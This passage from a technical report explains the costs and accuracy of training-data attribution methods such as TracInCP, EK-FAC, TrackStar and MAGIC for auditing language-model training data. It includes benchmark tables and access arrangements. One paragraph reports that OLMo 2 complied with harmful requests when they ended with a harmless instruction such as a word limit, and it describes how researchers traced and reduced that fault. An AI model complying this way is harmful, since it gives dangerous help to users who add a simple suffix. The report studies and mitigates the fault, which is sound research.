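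*Random projection* shrinks each gradient to a much shorter list of numbers. To get each new number, the auditor multiplies every entry of the gradient by a random number and adds up the results, using the same random numbers for the query and all the documents. In the worked example, the query's first gradient was (2, 1) and candidate A's was (1, 1), so their true product is 3. If each random number is either +1 or −1, the pair (+1, +1) shrinks the gradients to 3 and 2, whose product is 6. The pair (+1, −1) shrinks them to 1 and 0, whose product is 0. Both estimates are wrong, but their average is 3, and a longer list averages more of these estimates.

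When gradients are divided by their lengths and compressed to *d* numbers each, the typical error in a score is about 1/√d, or 0.004 for 65,536 numbers. Two documents whose true scores differ by 0.05 will almost certainly stay in the right order, but two that differ by 0.001 could easily swap. Among a million unrelated documents, the highest score would be about 0.02 by chance, so a true source that scored 0.01 would not stand out.

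At 2 bytes per number, a million documents at ten checkpoints now take about 1.3 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. The table of random numbers would be far larger than the model, so in practice researchers project each layer separately. For each token, a layer's gradient is built from two short lists of numbers, the layer's input *a* and the gradient *g* of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Shrinking *a* and *g* with two small random tables has the same effect as projecting the layer's whole gradient with one large table.

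The short lists also make it possible to compute exact products without building the full gradient. For a document with lists *a*, *g* and a query with lists *a′*, *g′*,

product for one layer = Σ (a_t · a′_s) × (g_t · g′_s), over every token *t* of the document and *s* of the query

In a layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs, the full gradient has 67 million entries, while the lists for a 100-token query have 1.6 million. The lists are larger than the gradient for texts longer than 4,096 tokens, so storing the lists instead saves space on queries and short passages but not on a 12,000-token paper.

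The auditor can also avoid storing the documents' gradients. Bergson, an open-source library by Quirke and colleagues, can score each document's gradient against a fixed set of queries and keep only the scores. For a million documents and 100 queries, the scores take up 400 megabytes at 4 bytes each. But a new query then requires another pass over all the documents. Auditors will often think of new queries after seeing the first results, so they should either write the control questions and wrong answers in advance or keep the projected gradients.

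### What the shortcuts cost in accuracy

Compression seems to do more harm on larger models. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) tested TrackStar with projected gradients of different lengths. The results had begun to level off by 65,536 numbers on models with 154 million and 1 billion weights, but were still improving at that length on the model with 8 billion. They stopped there because of the storage required. They suspect that tracing facts requires especially long projected gradients because there are so many people, places and things to distinguish.

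Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured both accuracy and speed in *dattri-LLM*, a paper presenting another attribution library. They trained three existing models for 16 more steps on 512 short passages, then repeated the training 50 times, leaving out one passage each time. The table gives the rank correlation between each method's scores and the real effects of leaving passages out, and the time each method needed to score 64 queries on one B200, a newer Nvidia GPU.

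| Method | GPT-2 (124 million weights) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, ten samples of 512 weights per layer | 0.680 (10 s) | 0.526 (51 s) | 0.437 (73 s) |
| AdamW-influence, ten samples of 8,192 weights per layer | 0.762 (28 s) | 0.639 (103 s) | 0.633 (170 s) |
| AdamW-influence, all weights | 0.845 (1,137 s) | out of memory | out of memory |
| EK-FAC, projected | 0.699 (15 s) | 0.420 (50 s) | 0.303 (126 s) |
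| EK-FAC, full | 0.664 (17 s) | 0.434 (447 s) | 0.402 (3,444 s) |
| TrackStar | 0.523 (34 s) | 0.332 (289 s) | 0.374 (368 s) |
| SOURCE | 0.773 (846 s) | 0.275 (28,026 s) | out of disk space |
| MAGIC | 0.833 (1,265 s) | out of memory | out of memory |

Projection did not lower EK-FAC's correlation on GPT-2, but on the 7-billion-weight model it cut the correlation by a quarter while making the method 27 times faster. The gap between the two sample sizes for AdamW-influence also widens from left to right. An auditor who tests a compression setting on a small model may therefore overestimate how well it will work on a large one. However, the training runs were very short, and Liu and colleagues did not include TracInCP in this test.

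AdamW-influence uses samples of weights instead of a projection because AdamW rescales each weight separately, and a projection mixes the weights together. The auditor has to correct for the optimiser before compressing.

Another shortcut is to use only the gradient of the model's last layer, as SELECT does when it searches for training data. The auditor then skips most of the backward calculation, which cuts the computation by up to two thirds. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and 8,192 numbers per token, the last layer has about a billion weights, so its gradients still need projecting. How much accuracy an audit would lose is unclear, but LESSER got different rankings from the output layer and the whole model, which suggests the shortcut may be unreliable for identifying a particular document.

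### How far the methods have scaled

Chang and colleagues have come closest to scoring a full pretraining corpus. They trained their 8-billion-weight model twice through C4, which contains 160 billion tokens of English web text in 365 million passages. They computed a projected gradient for every passage and scored all the passages against 5,415 factual queries, without first narrowing them by word search. By the formula above, computing the gradients took about half as much computation as training the model.

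The index took up 87 terabytes, at 4 bytes per number, and covered only the final checkpoint. Chang and colleagues suspect that the model had learned some very common facts so early that their gradients had shrunk by that checkpoint. Using ten checkpoints would reduce that problem but require 870 terabytes. With the same storage per token, an index of 15 trillion tokens would need about 8,000 terabytes for each checkpoint.

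The newer libraries can handle much larger models, but researchers have so far timed them on small amounts of text. Quirke and colleagues collected gradients for 10 million tokens on models with up to 12 billion weights, using up to 16 A100s, an older type of GPU. Liu and colleagues timed both libraries on models with up to 110 billion weights, using four H200s and 512 passages of 512 tokens each. The table gives passages per second.

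| Model size (weights) | Gradient product, dattri-LLM | Gradient product, Bergson | EK-FAC, dattri-LLM | EK-FAC, Bergson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 299 | 57.9 | 174 | 1.7 |
| 14 billion | 49.9 | 24.6 | 38.6 | out of memory |
| 72 billion | 8.6 | 6.1 | 7.2 | out of memory |
| 110 billion | 6.9 | 4.9 | 5.6 | out of memory |

The comparison comes from dattri-LLM's own developers, and its EK-FAC columns are not directly comparable because Bergson computed the curvature at full size while dattri-LLM compressed it. Both libraries can compute the gradient product, which is one term of TracInCP's sum, for a model the size of the one in the cost example. At 8.6 passages per second, a billion tokens at ten checkpoints would take about 2,500 GPU-hours, close to the 2,900 estimated above. That estimate is therefore realistic if the speed holds over a much longer job.

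### Differentiating through the run

MAGIC follows a document's effect through every training step, which costs far more than TracInCP. In the 70-billion-weight example, a single MAGIC query would cost at least $33 million, the price of three training runs. TracInCP can reuse its document gradients across queries.

MAGIC also has to return to earlier states of the run, and there are too many to save them all. Quirke and colleagues describe two methods that save only some. The first saves a number of states that grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, but repeats much of the training to recreate the others. The second saves a number that grows with the square root and repeats less. Each state consists of the weights and AdamW's two running averages, which take up 840 GB for 70 billion weights at 4 bytes per number. Ignoring constant factors, a run of a million steps would need about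 20 saved states (roughly 17 TB) with the first method or about 1,000 (roughly 840 TB) with the second.

In Liu and colleagues' test, MAGIC ran out of memory on a 1.5-billion-weight model, but they gave each method only one GPU, so this is not a firm limit. Quirke and colleagues ran MAGIC on a 6.9-billion-weight model in their biology experiment by training only a small set of added weights. An auditor can't do this if the developer has already trained the model in the ordinary way. For an existing pretraining run, an auditor can realistically use TracInCP, a single-checkpoint method, or perhaps SOURCE.

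### Comparing activations instead of gradients

A model's *activations* are the numbers it computes internally while it reads a text. They need no backward calculation and are much shorter than gradients, so comparing them takes far less computation.

Xiao and Aranguri used model activations to trace a fault in OLMo 2, an open model. Its developers had trained it on 378,341 preference pairs, each with a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. The trained model sometimes complied with harmful requests if they ended with a harmless instruction such as a word limit. The researchers took 150 prompts that triggered the fault and averaged the difference in activations between a harmful and a harmless answer to each. They then computed the difference in activations between the preferred and rejected answers in each training pair, and ranked the pairs by how closely this difference aligned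 with the average. This took 12 H100-hours, compared with 128 for LESS, a gradient method.

They checked both rankings by removing the top pairs and retraining. The model originally gave harmful answers 7.6% of the time.

| Pairs removed | Activations | Gradients (LESS) | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 5.1% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| 12,000 | 3.3% | 3.1% | 8.2% |
| 30,000 | 2.9% | 5.8% | 6.7% |

Activations worked better than gradients when the researchers removed a lot of data, but gradients worked better for the shortest list of examples. The gradient result is therefore more relevant to an auditor who can read only a few documents. The experiment covered only one fault in one family of models. The method also works by subtracting a rejected answer from a preferred one, and pretraining documents have no rejected version.

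An even cheaper option is to convert each passage to a short list of numbers that represents its meaning, then look for passages whose lists are close to the one for the model's answer. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues built such an index for Steerling-8B, a model they designed to be easier to explain (*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, 2026). The index covers 1.5 trillion tokens in about 11 billion passages and takes up 808 GB. It covers nine times as much text as Chang and colleagues' index in less than a hundredth of the space. A separate model with 0.6 billion weights computes the lists, and a small network translates Steerling's internal state into the same form.

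When Madsen and colleagues searched for passages already in the index, the right passage appeared in the top ten 96.8% of the time. This shows that the compressed search works, but not that the passages it finds caused the model's answers. Madsen and colleagues call the method a proxy for influence and do not claim it is causal. A separate model produces the passage lists, so the lists would be the same whether or not Steerling had trained on the text. An auditor can use a search like this to narrow a large pool before computing gradients, but shouldn't treat its ranking as evidence about training.

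### Access to the run

Each item the developer provides makes a different part of the calculation possible. The sizes in the table are for 70 billion weights.

| Item | What it allows | What the auditor can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at several checkpoints (140 GB each) | TracInCP, SOURCE, the memorisation test | Score documents at the final checkpoint only |
| Learning rates | Correct weighting of the checkpoints | Assume a typical schedule or weight them equally |
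| Optimiser state (560 GB per checkpoint) | Approximate correction for AdamW's rescaling | Guess the rescaling or assume plain gradient descent |
| Data in its original order | Segment retraining, AdamW-influence, MAGIC | Use methods that do not need the exact steps |

The correction for AdamW is only approximate because, as Liu and colleagues note, it depends on the optimiser's state at the step that used the document. A developer could make it exact by recording gradients during training. dattri-LLM can do this without changes to the training code, and it labels each record with a hash of the text. If the developer recorded everything honestly, an auditor could look up a candidate document's hash, as long as the text was divided in exactly the same way. But a developer hiding documents could switch off the recording while training on them.

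Many open models, including Llama and Qwen, come with only their final weights. Quirke and colleagues point out that this limits MAGIC and SOURCE to fine-tuning that researchers do themselves. TrackStar and EK-FAC still work on the final weights.

### Stand-in models

If the developer won't share any weights, the auditor can't compute the model's gradients, but could train a similar, smaller model and compute gradients on that. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how well scores from such a stand-in predicted the effects of removing data from the real model, which was GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. They computed the scores with TRAK, a gradient method that uses random projection.

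| Stand-in model | Size relative to the real model | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 itself | 100% | 0.169 |
| DistilGPT2 | 66% | 0.165 |
| TinyStories-GPT2-3M | 3% | 0.104 |

The smallest stand-in kept over half of the accuracy, although the accuracy was low to begin with. In the image tests, architecture mattered more than size. When the real model was ResNet-9, a small image classifier, a deeper version of the same design scored 0.277 as a stand-in. ResNet-18, which is about the same size as that deeper version but has a related, different design, scored 0.099. Training the stand-ins to imitate the real model's outputs made little difference, so query access doesn't make up for not knowing the model's design.

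Zhang and colleagues also computed scores on GPT-2 before fine-tuning it on any of the text. The LDS was 0.182, compared with 0.161 after fine-tuning. This is useful for someone choosing training data in advance, but for an auditor it is further evidence that a high score does not prove a document was in the training data.

All these experiments assume that whoever does the attribution has the full training set. Zhang and colleagues say that the task as they define it can't be done without it, and they point to membership tests instead. An auditor could train a stand-in model on the declared corpus and use it to score candidate documents, but the results wouldn't show whether the developer had used them. This could also take a lot of compute. Training a model with 700 million weights on 15 trillion tokens takes 1% of the compute of the original run, or about 15 times as much as scoring a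 billion tokens on the real model. The auditor could reduce this by training on a sample.

### Would developers agree to it?

Developers have their own reasons to use attribution, which could help them find the data behind a false or biased answer, choose what data to buy or remove, and understand why a model behaves as it does. Researchers at Google DeepMind developed TrackStar, so at least one large developer has invested in the research, but outsiders can't easily tell how much any developer uses such tools on commercial models.

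Giving an auditor access is less attractive to developers. They compete partly on how they select their data, and checkpoints and training logs reveal a lot about that. Some of the data may be private or under a licence that forbids sharing it. A high score for a copyrighted book could also lead to a lawsuit, even if the developer never used the book. An outside audit mostly benefits other people, such as rightsholders and the public, and neither of the disclosure laws described earlier requires developers to provide attribution.

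A developer might accept a narrower arrangement in which it keeps the weights and the corpus, scores the documents that the auditor submits, and returns only the scores. This protects its secrets but gives it control of the evidence. The developer could alter a score or use a different checkpoint, and it would learn which documents the auditor suspects. To reduce these risks, the auditor could mix the suspected documents with many others, require the developer to commit to a hash of each checkpoint beforehand, and recompute a random sample of the scores on the developer's machines.
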